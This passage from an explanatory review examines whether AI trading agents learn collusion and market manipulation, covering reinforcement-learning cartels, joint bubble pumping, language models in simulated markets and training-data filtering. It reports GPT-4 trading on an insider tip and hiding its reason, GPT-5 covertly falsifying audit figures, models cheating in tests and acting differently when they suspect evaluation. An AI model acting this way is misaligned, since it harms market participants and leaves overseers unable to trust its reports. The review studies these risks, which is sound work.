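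Each program learned by Q-learning, as Byrd's did. It chose among 15 order sizes based on the previous price, the previous value and the current value. With prices and values rounded to a grid, its table held 46,500 numbers, compared with 768 in Byrd's. It placed orders at random at first and experimented less over time. By the end, it had tried each order size more than a million times through random choices alone. The programs couldn't exchange messages, and neither had any information that the other existed.

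### Holding back under threat

When the noise traders' orders were tiny, the programs scored about 0.75, which means they earned roughly 10 per cent more than competing speculators would have. Each made about $54 a period on average, almost all of it from the contrarian investors. Those investors would have lost about nine tenths of that to competing speculators.

The programs held back because trading aggressively led to a period of lower profits. In what economists call a *price-trigger strategy*, each program trades cautiously as long as the price stays near the level that cautious trading would produce, and trades aggressively for a while if the price moves too far from it. The programs don't need to see each other's orders. If cautious trading would put the price of an asset worth $2 near $1.50, a price well above that is a sign that a trader bought too much.

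In the example, a speculator who cheats on the cartel gains $6.94 immediately. Each period of competition afterwards costs it $6.94 compared with staying in the cartel. The programs gave each later period 0.95 times the weight of the one before, so one period of punishment costs $6.60, which is too little to deter cheating, and two periods cost $12.86, which is enough. This assumes that the asset is worth $2 every time. If the weight were only 0.4, even endless punishment would cost only $4.63, and cheating would be profitable. When Dou and colleagues raised the weight from 0.05 to 0.95, the programs colluded more.

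The programs didn't work any of this out. They got there through the corrections to their tables:

1. While both programs were placing random orders, large orders earned the most, so the tables gave large orders high values in every situation.
2. As they experimented less, both programs kept placing large orders. The price kept moving a long way towards the asset's value, profits fell, and so did the values in the table for the situation "the last price moved a lot".
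3. Occasionally the last price had moved only a little. A large order then still looked best, but it led straight back to the unprofitable situation, so its value kept falling until a small order had the higher value.
4. Once both programs placed small orders after a small price move, the next price move was also small, and both earned more. This raised the value of small orders further.
5. After a large price move, a large order was still the best choice in the table. Any program that broke ranks therefore set off a bout of aggressive trading by both.

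Dou and colleagues tested this account by interfering with programs that had finished learning. They added an unexpected noise order that moved the price against the programs. When the order was about 0.25 per cent of a program's usual order, nothing changed. When it was 2.5, 11.5 or 15 per cent, both programs traded more aggressively in the next period, by similar amounts in all three cases, and somewhat more aggressively in the period after that. They also forced one program to place a larger order for a single period. That program made extra money at the other's expense, and in the next period both traded aggressively and earned less than usual. When they trained programs that couldn't see the previous price, the score dropped to zero.

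The last result is the most convincing because it shows that the programs could learn to compete, and did so once they could not detect cheating.

Yang (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, slides for a workshop discussion of the paper, asks whether the programs' strategies match the ones that economic theory predicts. In the quiet market, the programs react to a price shock much like ideal, fully rational speculators whose punishments last two periods, although Dou and colleagues chose the length and strength of the theoretical punishment to fit the programs. No small change of strategy would earn a program more, but the strategies don't meet every condition that theorists place on a rational cartel.

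### Holding back by mistake

Price triggers stop working when noise traders place large orders. If those orders typically amount to 100 contracts, they move the price by about 20 cents in a period, while a speculator who stops colluding moves it by 8 cents. The previous price is then weak evidence of what the other program did. In theory, rational speculators can't sustain a cartel in such a market, but the programs still earned more than competing speculators would have.

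They did so because they wrongly learned to avoid large orders. Suppose the asset is worth $2, both programs buy 167 contracts, and the noise traders buy 200. The price rises to $2.07, and each program loses about $11. If one of them had bought 125 contracts instead, it would have made about $2. Large orders still earn a good profit on average because they gain more when the noise traders sell, but their results vary more.

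Q-learning corrects overestimates more reliably than underestimates. After a run of good luck with large orders, the program keeps choosing them until their value in the table falls to a realistic level. After a run of bad luck, it stops choosing them, so their value stays too low. In the same way, a diner who gets food poisoning on her first visit to a restaurant probably won't go back, so she never finds out that the cooking is usually fine. Random experiments could correct an estimate that is too low, but in a noisy market the results of those experiments are unreliable.

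Dou and colleagues call this effect *over-pruning* and describe the result as collusion through "artificial stupidity". Both programs trade too cautiously, and each benefits from the other's mistake. When the researchers forced one program to trade more aggressively for a period, it gained at the other's expense, as in the quiet market. But the other program didn't react, and the first went back to its old orders. Changing how much weight the programs gave to future profits also had almost no effect, since they weren't trading cautiously to avoid future punishment.

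More noise therefore lowers the score in quiet markets, because cheating becomes harder to detect and collusion weakens, but raises it in very noisy markets, because over-pruning gets worse and profits rise. The score is lowest in between, where prices are too noisy for punishment to work well but luck isn't strong enough to put the programs off large orders. The paper reports average profits above the competitive level at every amount of noise, so it's more accurate to say that collusion is weakest in this middle range than to say, as Goldstein does, that the programs don't collude there.

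### Whether it counts as collusion

Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, argues that "collusion" is the wrong word because it means a secret agreement, and Dou and colleagues themselves say there was no agreement, communication or intent. This is a fair complaint about ordinary English, and it might matter in court, but it doesn't affect what the programs did to prices. Dou and colleagues define collusion by behaviour. Under their definition, speculators collude when they earn more than they would if they competed, and each could make a short-term gain at the others' expense but doesn't.

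Over-pruning fits that definition, but it is hard to call it a skill. Dou and colleagues acknowledge that Calvano and his co-authors might not have counted it as collusion, because it comes from an error in learning. A program that can reliably run a cartel should be able to detect cheating. The programs in the quiet market could do that, in the limited sense that their tables linked a large price move to a more aggressive order. The programs in the noisy market couldn't detect cheating, and a better learner could exploit them indefinitely.

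### Pumping a price together

In a pump and dump, traders have to hold back at some times, trade aggressively at others, and switch at about the same time as each other. Dou (2026), in *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*, describes a follow-up study with Goldstein and Ji that tested whether programs could learn to do this together.

The simulated market again has a few informed speculators. It also has trend followers, who buy because the price has been rising, and arbitrageurs, who trade against mispricing but only up to a limit. With unlimited money, arbitrageurs would sell as soon as the price rose above the asset's value, and no bubble could form.

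The programs in the collusion study learned only from what had already happened, which Goldstein calls "reactive" Q-learning. Such programs can learn to accept an early loss, but only after they have found the later profit by chance. For the follow-up, the researchers added a planning component, which helps a program anticipate how its present trades will change the situations it meets later.

According to Goldstein, the planning programs responded to good news about an asset by buying heavily at the same time, which raised the price by more than the news justified. Trend followers bought as well. The programs then gradually sold, and the price fell back to the asset's true value. They could also do the reverse after bad news, pushing the price too low and profiting from the recovery. In slides for the same talk, Goldstein (2026) calls the end of a bubble a "crash-like reversal".

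These programs exaggerated a real price movement rather than inventing one. They couldn't spread false news in the simulation, and they didn't need to, because the trend followers responded to the price itself, as they did in Mizuta's market.

Dou gives two reasons why such a scheme should be hard to sustain. Suppose two programs have each bought 100 shares at about $10, and trend followers have pushed the price to $12. If the programs sell slowly and together, each might average $11.40 a share. But a program that sells everything first might average $11.80 and leave its partner to sell at $10.50. Once the bubble is large, each program has a reason to abandon the plan, and a speculator who expects this has less reason to help build the bubble. Economists call this *time inconsistency*, which means a plan looks good at the start but stops being in anyone's interest halfway through.

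Punishment is also weak at the beginning. If one program doesn't buy its share, the price hardly rises, so the others have no bubble to burst and can't do much to hurt that program.

The planning programs overcame both difficulties, without communicating, by learning more elaborate versions of the price-trigger strategy. They didn't do so in every market; Dou reports that they settled on creating and exploiting bubbles when trend following was strong. With fewer trend followers to sell to, a bubble is worth less, and the incentive to sell early probably matters more.

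### How much generality mattered

None of these programs had ever seen a cartel or a pump and dump, so imitation can't explain what they learned. A simple learner found a way to collude, and one that could plan found a way to manipulate prices jointly. The experiments only partly support the idea that a still more capable learner would find even worse things to do.

The best evidence that general ability leads to manipulation comes from the planning study. In Goldstein's account, the planning programs produced the inflated price path and reactive Q-learning programs didn't, so planning seems to have caused the inflation in that market. But the researchers built the planning component, and the programs that had it could still only trade. A general learner needs to be able to plan, but a chess program plans well without being general. Manipulation doesn't always require planning either, since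 Byrd's program learned to spoof with a small table and Mizuta's search found a pump and dump with a list of orders. Planning may matter most when several learners have to coordinate.

In the collusion study, better learning sometimes increased collusion and sometimes reduced it. In the quiet market, programs that could see a longer history of prices and orders colluded more successfully. In the noisy market, the more accurate learners competed. Dou and colleagues varied the learning rate there. A lower rate makes learning slower but gives more accurate values, because it averages over more experience. Programs with the lowest rate scored only 0.1 to 0.2 for collusion, while those with the highest scored 0.8 to 0.9.

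Competition between firms may not eliminate the less accurate programs, even though a firm with a better one could exploit its rival. When Dou and colleagues let the programs choose their own learning rates, the programs tended to settle on high ones, which made them less accurate. Either program could have profited by switching to a lower rate alone, but the gain would have disappeared once the other did the same.

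Theory doesn't predict that a very intelligent speculator would collude either. In the quiet market, fully rational speculators can sustain a cartel, but competing in every period is also an equilibrium, meaning that no one gains by being the only one to change strategy. Reasoning ability alone doesn't determine whether they collude or compete. Unlike the table-based programs, a general AI could recognise that another trader is holding back and work out why. It might use that understanding to cooperate sooner or to cheat more cleverly.

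These experiments therefore support the claim that an AI could learn such skills, and they show that it doesn't need general intelligence to do so. They are much weaker evidence that general intelligence makes the skills easier to learn, though an ability to plan probably helps with some of them.

### From the simulation to an exchange

Goldstein considers the results quite credible as evidence about real markets. Researchers who experiment on people worry about *external validity*, which is whether people behave the same way outside the laboratory as inside it. Goldstein argues that this concern is unlikely to arise with AI agents because "they do not know the difference between the two".

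He is right that a Q-learning program won't behave better because somebody is watching, since its table of numbers doesn't record whether it is in a laboratory. (This may not hold for a general AI, which could notice that its market looked artificial.) But a program's behaviour also depends on what it learned from, which the researchers chose. Mizuta's algorithm manipulated the market when prices reacted to its trades but traded honestly when prices were fixed in advance, although it couldn't tell the two kinds of market apart either.

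In Dou and colleagues' results, the programs' behavior depended on the market. Price-trigger collusion appeared when there was little noise and the contrarian investors traded heavily. When those investors traded very little, it disappeared even if there was little noise. Joint manipulation appeared when trend followers were strong. To know whether either would happen on a particular exchange, one would have to know what its other traders are like, and Goldstein points out that no data show which firms use which algorithms. An early 2025 version of the collusion paper describes the study as qualitative and a proof of concept, which is more modest than his later remarks.

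The simulated contrarian investors also never learn. They kept trading by the same rule throughout the simulation, losing about $108 a period. This is more realistic than it sounds if they represent pension funds buying protection, since people knowingly pay more for insurance than they expect to get back. It is harder to defend for private investors who trade on price charts, at least over millions of periods. The market maker did adapt, by re-estimating its pricing rule from the last 10,000 periods, but the programs still colluded. In that respect the experiment was a tougher test than Byrd's.

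The choice of actions also makes the scores look more impressive than they are. The 15 order sizes ranged from slightly below the cartel's order to slightly above the competitive one. In the example with an asset worth $2, they ran from about 121 to 171 contracts. Two programs that had learned nothing and chose among them at random would earn about $60.29 each on average, which is a score of 0.68, or about two thirds of the way to a perfect cartel. A high score alone is therefore weak evidence that the programs learned to collude. This doesn't undermine the evidence for price triggers, which rests on how the programs reacted to interference and on their score of zero when they couldn't see the previous price.

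The programs also learned slowly. Dou and colleagues ran each simulation until neither program had changed its strategy for a million periods, which took between 20 million and 50 billion periods. A large cluster of computers can run that many in a few hours. On a real exchange, at one decision a second, it would take about 3.5 to 8,500 years of trading days, so a firm would have to do most of the training in a simulation.

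This makes collusion in particular harder. In the main experiments, the two programs learned together from the start, so each adapted to the other's strategy as it formed. Programs from rival firms would normally train separately before they met. A program that had learned to hold back with its training partner might then face one that had learned to compete, and would lose money until it learned to compete too.

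## How language models trained on human text behave in simulated markets

Dou and colleagues' programs began with no information about trading and needed at least 20 million rounds of practice. A language model begins with a great deal, because its training text includes court judgments, trading manuals and newspaper stories about fraud. It can usually explain how a pump and dump works before it has placed an order. But like a law professor who specialises in fraud, it may have this knowledge without the skill or disposition to manipulate a market. Byrd's spoofing program had the skill and disposition without knowing what spoofing is.

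### Recognising manipulation

Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *ReguSim*, tested the language models GPT-6 Astra from OpenAI, Claude Fable from Anthropic, and two Chinese models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. They showed each model up to nine neighbouring records from an invented trading log and asked whether one marked record was part of a manipulation. The 900 questions covered five techniques, including spoofing and pump and dump.

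The F1 scores below combine the share of a model's alarms that were right with the share of manipulative records it caught. A perfect score is 100. Half of the marked records were manipulative, so a model that raised an alarm on every record would score 66.7.

| | Spoofing | Pump and dump | All five techniques |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 80.6 | 36.6 | 60.6 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 75.9 | 43.5 | 62.4 |
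| Claude Fable | 83.5 | 45.5 | 70.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 74.9 | 71.4 | 70.9 |
| Alarm every time | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| Simple statistical classifier | 100.0 | 76.8 | 89.2 |

On spoofing, where large cancelled orders appear in the log, all four models did better than a baseline that always raises an alarm. On pump and dump, only Kimi did. Luo and colleagues trained the classifier on 900 labelled examples and gave the language models none, so the classifier had an advantage. Some of the correct answers also depended on details that the models couldn't see, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean ignorance. But the models scored 8 to 18 points higher when the trader names in the log hinted at each trader's role, so part of their apparent skill came from reading the names.

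Even a perfect score would show only that a model can recognise manipulation, not that it could carry it out.

### Following the rules while trading

Luo and colleagues also had the models trade. Each model started with $100,000 and made three decisions a day for ten simulated days. The market rules were loosely based on those of the United States, mainland China or Hong Kong, or were especially lax or strict. Under the Chinese rules, for example, a model couldn't sell shares on the day it bought them, or trade at a price more than 10 per cent away from the previous day's close. The instructions included the rules, and the simulator rejected any order that broke them.

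| | Orders rejected | Rejected for breaking a market rule | Rejected when told to be cautious | Rejected when told to be aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.9% | 8.0% | 3.2% | 14.6% |
| Claude Fable | 11.5% | 11.5% | 9.2% | 13.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 18.9% | 11.8% | 9.0% | 28.8% |

DeepSeek V4.1 Flash completed too few sessions for a fair comparison. Astra's rate is low partly because it traded so little, placing no orders in about 42 per cent of its sessions.

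A model can know a rule and still break it, as DeepSeek V4 Pro, an older model, did in one session. The price had risen from $102.30 to $118.10, above the permitted maximum of $112.53. The model wrote that the rise was "far exceeding the 10% daily band", but it also stated that its order complied with every rule, and it tried to sell 900 shares at $118.10.

A rejected order could reflect carelessness or a willingness to break rules, and the rates don't show which. The aggressive instructions raised the rates, which suggests that willingness plays some part. But the instructions also led the models to trade more, and the simulator didn't give them some facts they needed, such as how many of their shares they had bought that day.

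None of this was manipulation, because no order could move prices. The researchers had fixed the price path in advance, as Mizuta did when he replayed prices to his trading program.

### Bubbles in a forecasting game

Language models can affect prices in the market that Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, simulated. Cars Hommes, one of the paper's authors, had run the same market with human volunteers for a 2008 study. Six participants play advisers to pension funds and forecast the price of a share in each of 50 periods. If they expect a higher price tomorrow, their funds buy more and the price rises today:

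price = (average forecast + 3) / 1.05

The 3 is the average dividend, and the 1.05 reflects a 5 per cent interest rate. The share is worth 3 / 0.05 = 60, and if everyone forecasts 60, the price is 63 / 1.05 = 60. But if everyone forecasts 100, the price is 103 / 1.05, or about 98. Participants earn up to 1,300 points per period for an accurate forecast and nothing if they miss by more than 7, so a group that keeps forecasting 100 earns about 93 per cent of the maximum even though the share is worth only 60.

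Saxena and colleagues ran this market with 15 language models, usually with six copies of the same model. They counted a bubble whenever the price stayed above 300, five times the share's value, for at least three periods.

| Six participants | Runs with a bubble | Average overpricing | Periods from start to peak | Periods for the price to halve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 83% | 240% | 15.6 | 3.2 |
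| Qwen3-14B | 100% | 325% | 6.6 | 8.6 |
| o3 | 100% | 142% | 8.2 | 2.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 40% | 212% | 12.7 | 12.3 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 1% | – | – |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0% | 0% | – | – |

Five of the 15 models formed bubbles. Another seven didn't, but most of their forecasts were systematically off. The remaining three worked out that the share was worth 60 and forecast that figure or one very close to it.

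Saxena and colleagues think bubbles come mainly from moderately capable models, because weaker models can't project an accelerating trend and stronger ones calculate the right price and stick to it. Qwen3-14B, a fairly small model from Alibaba, fits this account. It stopped forming bubbles when the researchers switched off its reasoning mode, in which it works through a problem at length before answering.

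The strong models behaved differently when the researchers put one Gemini-3-Flash or GPT-5 Mini in a market with five copies of Qwen3-14B. The single strong model began by forecasting 60, but the price soared, those forecasts earned nothing, and it started following the trend. GPT-5 Mini did this cautiously and earned 320 points per period, compared with 406 for the Qwen copies. Gemini-3-Flash based its forecasts on what it predicted the other participants would forecast, and earned 536 points while the Qwen copies earned 388. Its presence also made the bubbles rise and burst faster.

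A manipulator needs to predict how other traders will behave, so Gemini's success is some evidence that a language model can have part of the skill. But there is no sign that Gemini tried to move the price. It followed a bubble that the Qwen copies were already creating. The game rewards accurate forecasts rather than buying low and selling high, and each forecast counts for only one-sixth of the average.

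Gemini may also have had an unfair advantage. It sometimes referred to the price formula, which the instructions didn't include, and it could identify the 2008 experiment when asked. Saxena and colleagues found no sign that Qwen3-14B knew the experiment. Gemini probably got some of its understanding of the market from its training text, though it can't simply have been repeating what it had read, since it began by forecasting 60 rather than a bubble.

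Strong models don't always keep a market calm. When the researchers mixed six models, only two of which formed bubbles on their own, about half of the 50 runs produced a bubble. The market was more stable in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), where one kind of language model traded alongside programs that bought and sold at random. Prices moved closer to the asset's true value as the share of language models rose. Random traders don't create a trend that a clever forecaster could profit from joining.

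### Whether the models are copying people

In *Dissecting AI Trading*, Ouyang and Sui (2026) tested whether language models make the same mistakes as human investors. They gave 20 copies of a model some cash and shares, let them trade with each other for 20 rounds, and repeated this with 14 models. A share was worth 14 throughout, and the models had the information to work that out.

The models extrapolated recent price changes, as many people do. After a 10 per cent price rise, their forecast of the current round's return was about 1.2 percentage points higher, and their forecast for ten rounds later was about 6 points higher. In bubbles, the models more often wrote in their notes that the price was too high and that they planned to sell to a later buyer. Someone running a pump and dump reasons the same way when selling, though a speculator who joins a bubble hasn't necessarily caused it.

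The models also tended to sell shares that had gained value and keep those that had lost it, as investors often do. Economists call this the *disposition effect*. The evidence for it here is weaker than it looks, because Ouyang and Sui treated each model's original shares as if it had bought them at 14. A "gain" on those shares therefore means that the price is above what they are worth, and a sensible trader would sell then too. The effect persisted after they controlled for the models' price forecasts, but for any given forecast, a higher current price is still a stronger reason to sell.

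Ouyang and Sui suggest that the models absorbed these habits from human writing. They also give three reasons to think the models are doing more than superficial mimicry: market-wide patterns emerged from the interaction of many agents, the models responded to instructions that encouraged or discouraged particular habits, and some models formed huge bubbles while others priced the shares almost perfectly.

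These reasons are only weak evidence against imitation. Twenty traders who each copy a trend-chasing investor will produce a bubble even if none of them has read about bubbles. A good imitator also responds to instructions. The differences between models could come from their training. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B typically mispriced the shares by about 10.7, while its successor, Llama 3.3 70B, mispriced them by about 0.2.

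The best evidence against simple copying is that the models often don't behave like people. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) found that the models it tested traded closer to a share's true value than people do. In *Behavioral Consistency Validation for LLM Agents* (2026), models could switch trading styles during a simulated year, and their switches only partly matched theories about human investors. Qwen3-14B's bubbles formed more than twice as fast as the human ones and took much longer to deflate. Ouyang and Sui's models acted on their own forecasts much more consistently than human investors do.

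Imitation probably explains some of the models' habits, but nobody has compared these models with a similar one trained on text without finance. If the models copied people, they mostly copied ordinary investors, who are more often victims of manipulation than manipulators. A model that buys because the price has been rising is the kind of trader that Mizuta's program exploited.

### Posts that move a price

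None of the programs that learned from profit alone could write rumours. In *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents*, Byrd (2025) connected a reinforcement learning program to Llama 3.2, a small language model from Meta, so that it could write them.

About every 30 seconds, the program chose how many shares to buy or sell and a sentiment score from −1 to 1. Byrd's software turned the score into a phrase such as "extremely negative" and prompted Llama to write a social media post about the stock with that sentiment. About once a minute, another simulated trader classified a sample of recent posts as positive, neutral or negative and bought or sold accordingly. The rest of the market consisted of real Nasdaq orders, which Byrd replayed through a simulated exchange.

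The program's only reward was the change in the value of its account, and it had no information about what the second number did. Its average profit was about $533 when it couldn't post and $803 when it could, a rise of 50 per cent. Being able to post improved its results in seven of the nine securities that Byrd tested.

The skill was split between the program, which learned which mood to choose and when, and Llama, which had learned from human text to write like an excited stock analyst. Llama's posts were fluent but often nonsensical. One accused other traders of a pump and dump and mentioned a sale of 10,000 shares that never happened.

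There are good reasons to doubt the size of the effect. For most of the stocks, profits typically varied by well over a thousand dollars from trial to trial, and Byrd ran only 20 trials per stock in each condition, so chance could account for part of the difference. He also tested the program on the same hours of trading it had learned from. The reader of the posts lost only about $2 more on average when the program could post, so nearly all of the extra $270 must have come from trading against the replayed orders, whose owners couldn't react.

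The victim was also very easy to fool, because it took every post at face value and never learned to discount the feed. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, predicted that AI would become superhuman at persuasion well before it became superhuman at general intelligence (Fortune, 2023). If he was right, a harmful skill could emerge before general intelligence. But Byrd's program only had to produce text that a simple classifier would label positive or negative, not persuade anyone.

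In *Your Agent Says Yes* (2026), language model agents also carried out a whole scheme in a simulated market. They launched an asset, promoted it and sold their holdings, but the researchers had given them roles and much of the scheme's structure.

### Insider trading under pressure

In 2023, Jérémy Scheurer and his co-authors at Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for deception, ran the best-known test of whether a language model would commit a financial crime. They had GPT-4 manage a simulated share portfolio. *AI Decides to Engage in Insider Trading* (Schneier, 2023) describes how they put it under pressure. A manager emailed that the company was doing badly and needed better results next quarter, the model failed to find low-risk and medium-risk trades, and a colleague predicted a market downturn. Another employee then passed on a confidential tip about a merger and made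 clear that management wouldn't approve of trading on it.

GPT-4 often traded on the insider tip and then hid its reason. According to Live Science's *ChatGPT will lie, cheat and use insider trading when under pressure*, the model wrote private reasoning and a separate public explanation for each trade, so the researchers could compare the two.

The result depended heavily on the pressure. Without any pressure, GPT-4 never made the illegal trade. When the researchers left out only the email about the company's poor performance, it made the trade 10 per cent of the time and concealed the tip 61 per cent of the time. When they kept the pressure but discouraged illegal trades, it made the trade about 8 per cent of the time, but then concealed the tip about 95 per cent of the time.

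GPT-4's insider trading, like any insider trading, is evidence about disposition rather than skill. One reader of Schneier's post compared the model to an actor improvising the part of a trader, drawing on real and fictional traders in its training text. This explanation is plausible, and it would make the crime a kind of imitation. It is less reassuring than it sounds, because a model imitating a trader can still place real orders if it has access to a brokerage account.

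Another experiment distinguished more clearly between what models know and how they tend to act. Researchers asked several models to play the head of a financial firm who could use customers' money to repay the firm's debts. When asked about a custodian's legal duties, GPT-4o named the misuse of customer funds as a typical violation, but when it played the role, it misused the funds in every run of the basic version. However, one attempt to reproduce such behaviour failed when a model playing a political campaign manager refused to release damaging private information about a rival, even under pressure.

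Newer models seem to behave better in scenarios like these, though not perfectly. Claude models haven't made the illegal trade in Scheurer's scenario, but the scenario became public before recent models finished training, so they may recognise it. In Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*, GPT-5 acted covertly against its instructions or its users' interests in 2.46 per cent of tests, about half the rate of the older o3. Its misconduct included giving auditors falsified measurements to avoid regulatory violations.

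The UK government's AI Security Institute found higher rates of rule-breaking in cybersecurity tests, where models had to find a hidden piece of text without breaking stated limits. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports rates of 12.6 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 9.1 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7, over more than 475 runs each. Most of the models didn't admit it afterwards. The results suggest that some 2026 models still break explicit rules when a shortcut leads to the goal, though the tests didn't involve trading.

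### What a refusal can prove

*TradeGauntlet* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) gave two Claude models legitimate trading tasks in a simulated order book. The models set off no spoofing alerts, only alerts for accidentally trading with themselves. One of them, Sonnet 5.5, refused in all 240 rounds when asked to devise a spoofing schedule that would escape detection.

A model that refuses to spoof may still be able to do it. Suppose we think there is an even chance that it has the skill, and that its training makes it refuse such requests either way. After 240 refusals, the chance is still even, because a model without the skill would also have refused every time. The refusals are evidence that the model knows what spoofing is, since it has to recognise a request for spoofing to decline it for that reason.

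The best way to separate refusal from ability is to test a "helpful-only" model, a version without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. In Apollo Research's tests, the helpful-only version of GPT-5 took covert actions 28.36 per cent of the time, more than eleven times as often as the ordinary version. The two versions presumably had similar abilities, so most of the difference was in how inclined they were to act covertly.

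To find out whether a language model can spoof, researchers would need to put a helpful-only version into a market where other traders react and adapt, and measure its profit. None of these experiments did that. A model that refuses to spoof might also be bad at it, so a refusal doesn't show that it can.

Whether an AI refuses also depends on how someone asks. A customer who connects an AI to a brokerage account and tells it to make money hasn't mentioned spoofing, so the AI has no harmful request to refuse. If it then found that placing and cancelling large orders was profitable, it would have to notice for itself that this was manipulation. It might also notice and go ahead, as DeepSeek V4 Pro did when it noticed that the price was outside the permitted range and placed the order anyway.

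### From simulated accounts to real ones

Goldstein's argument that AI agents can't tell a laboratory from a real market is weaker for language models, which sometimes say they think they are being tested. According to *Scheming research*, Apollo Research's list of its evaluations, Meta's Muse Spark did so more often than any model Apollo had assessed before. A model that suspects a test may follow the rules more carefully than it would with a real account.

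A simulation may also leave out the opportunity or the pressure to misbehave. Agents in Luo and colleagues' market couldn't manipulate prices, so their behavior there doesn't show whether they would. GPT-4 didn't misbehave in the insider trading test until the researchers added the emails and the failed trades. Real customers will put agents under combinations of pressure that no tester has thought of, and will run them for much longer than ten simulated days.

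Finally, tests are too small to rule out rare misconduct. If a model manipulated the market in 1 per cent of sessions, a tester who ran 300 sessions would have about a 5 per cent chance of seeing no manipulation (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). At that rate, a broker whose customers ran 50,000 sessions a day would have about 500 cases daily.

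## What AI models can do beyond the human examples they were trained on

A language model that can explain a pump and dump learned the explanation from people. If it learned all its skills that way, a developer could stop it from learning to manipulate markets by leaving the subject out of its training text. But if it can also work out things that nobody wrote down, leaving the subject out gives only partial protection. Some researchers have tested whether models can do this by removing a subject and checking what the model can still do. Others have given models problems whose solutions don't appear in any human text.

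### Copying people and predicting them

What we might call the *copying view* is that language models get nearly all their ability from human work. People who hold this view argue, much as Chollet did about chess programs, that a model may be good at many jobs only because its training text contains what millions of people have learned. Its competence is therefore weak evidence of how well it would do a job that nobody has described.

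Other researchers think that a model can surpass people by learning to predict them. Suppose a newspaper reports that the price of a thinly traded share went from $4.10 to $4.35 after a huge order. The journalist read the second price off a screen, but a model predicting the same sentence has to estimate how far an order of that size moves a share of that kind. This is harder, and it is part of what a manipulator needs to know.

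Training rewards a model for making such estimates well, but doesn't guarantee that it will learn to, because reducing errors elsewhere may be easier. Defenders of the copying view add that having a model imitate people who reason well has usually been an easier way to get good reasoning from it.

The two sides disagree most about reinforcement learning. AlphaZero and Byrd's spoofing program show that reward can produce skills without human examples. Defenders of the copying view accept this but expect such skills to be narrow, because developers can reward only what they can measure. Their opponents think reinforcement learning already accounts for much of what recent models can do.

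Even a model that only copied people could outperform them, because a perfect copy of one competent trader could trade in 10,000 accounts at once without getting tired.

### Removing a subject from the training text

If a model's knowledge of a subject comes from copying, a model that has never read about the subject shouldn't know about it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this for harmless facts closely related to one hazardous scientific subject, while looking for a way to make models safer when developers publish them for anyone to download and modify.

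The researchers had a language model list key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject. They removed every training document that contained at least two of the terms, which was about 8 per cent of the main training text. In a less strict version, a second program checked some of the flagged documents and restored the harmless ones. The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on the remaining text and compared them with a model of the same size trained on the unfiltered text.

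The standard test of what the models knew has four possible answers to each question, so guessing should score 25 per cent, but always choosing the longest answer scored 46 per cent. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. They also ran a version in which the model rated each answer separately, so it couldn't compare them.

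| What the researchers did | What the filtered models could do |
|---|---|
| Had them rate each answer separately | About as well as chance |
| Gave them the multiple-choice test | Much worse than the unfiltered model |
| Tested their general knowledge | No noticeable loss |
| Trained them further on Wikipedia text | No recovery of the missing knowledge |
| Trained them further on the missing subject | Little recovery after 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens |
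| Put a passage containing the answer in the prompt | Answered well |

The result for further training on the missing subject is impressive by the standards of the field. Developers more often try to suppress a subject after the model has learned it, and other researchers have usually undone this with at most a few hundred steps of further training. O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone able to run 100 steps can probably run thousands, so good text on the subject is harder to come by than the ability to run more steps. Other researchers had spent more than $200,000 making the dataset and test that O'Brien and colleagues used.

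They also trained models on false information about the subject, expecting the models' ignorance to last longer. This didn't help much and often raised the models' scores, perhaps because the false documents still taught them the subject's vocabulary.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical content from models' training data while trying to keep biology. They compared removing whole documents with removing only the medical words and phrases inside them. Removing only the words and phrases did less damage to neighbouring subjects, and worked better as the models got bigger. With this method, their largest model, which had 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. When they removed whole documents, the figure was about one-thirtieth.

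On two medical exams, the filtered models scored close to chance. They could still write fluently, but one described bone cysts as "a type of bacteria".

However, a model can learn from small amounts of text that a filter misses. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early language model, was trained on English documents but picked up some basic French from phrases inside them.

### Whether a filter would work for market manipulation

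These experiments are good evidence that models get facts by copying, but much weaker evidence about skills, because the researchers only asked the models questions and didn't let them experiment. Nobody can work out the result of a laboratory procedure by thinking alone. Spoofing, by contrast, combines ordinary facts in a particular way. Exchanges let traders cancel orders, some traders read the order book, and a long queue of buyers tends to push the price up. A developer who removed every document about spoofing would still leave these facts in trading manuals, and removing the manuals too would produce a model that couldn't trade.

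Filtering also stops working once the AI gets the information another way. A customer could paste in the appeal court's opinion on Coscia, or the AI could find it with a web search. The filtered models in O'Brien and colleagues' study could answer questions from a passage they were given, though that is much easier than using one to trade. Sarao already knew what spoofing was, and still took months to make money from it.

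Removing market manipulation from a model's training data could make misconduct more likely, because a model that had never read about spoofing wouldn't know it was illegal. After Rathi and Radford trained their models to decline medical questions, the models whose original training data had individual medical words removed declined about twice as often as the unfiltered one, apparently because they recognised the material as unfamiliar. That wouldn't help with spoofing, because placing and cancelling orders would still be familiar.

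O'Brien and colleagues note that filtering training data hasn't reliably stopped models from producing toxic text or trying to comply with harmful requests. They suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small number of documents, but not for general tendencies. If they are right, removing accounts of fraud from the data wouldn't make a model honest.

### Working out a missing fact from hints

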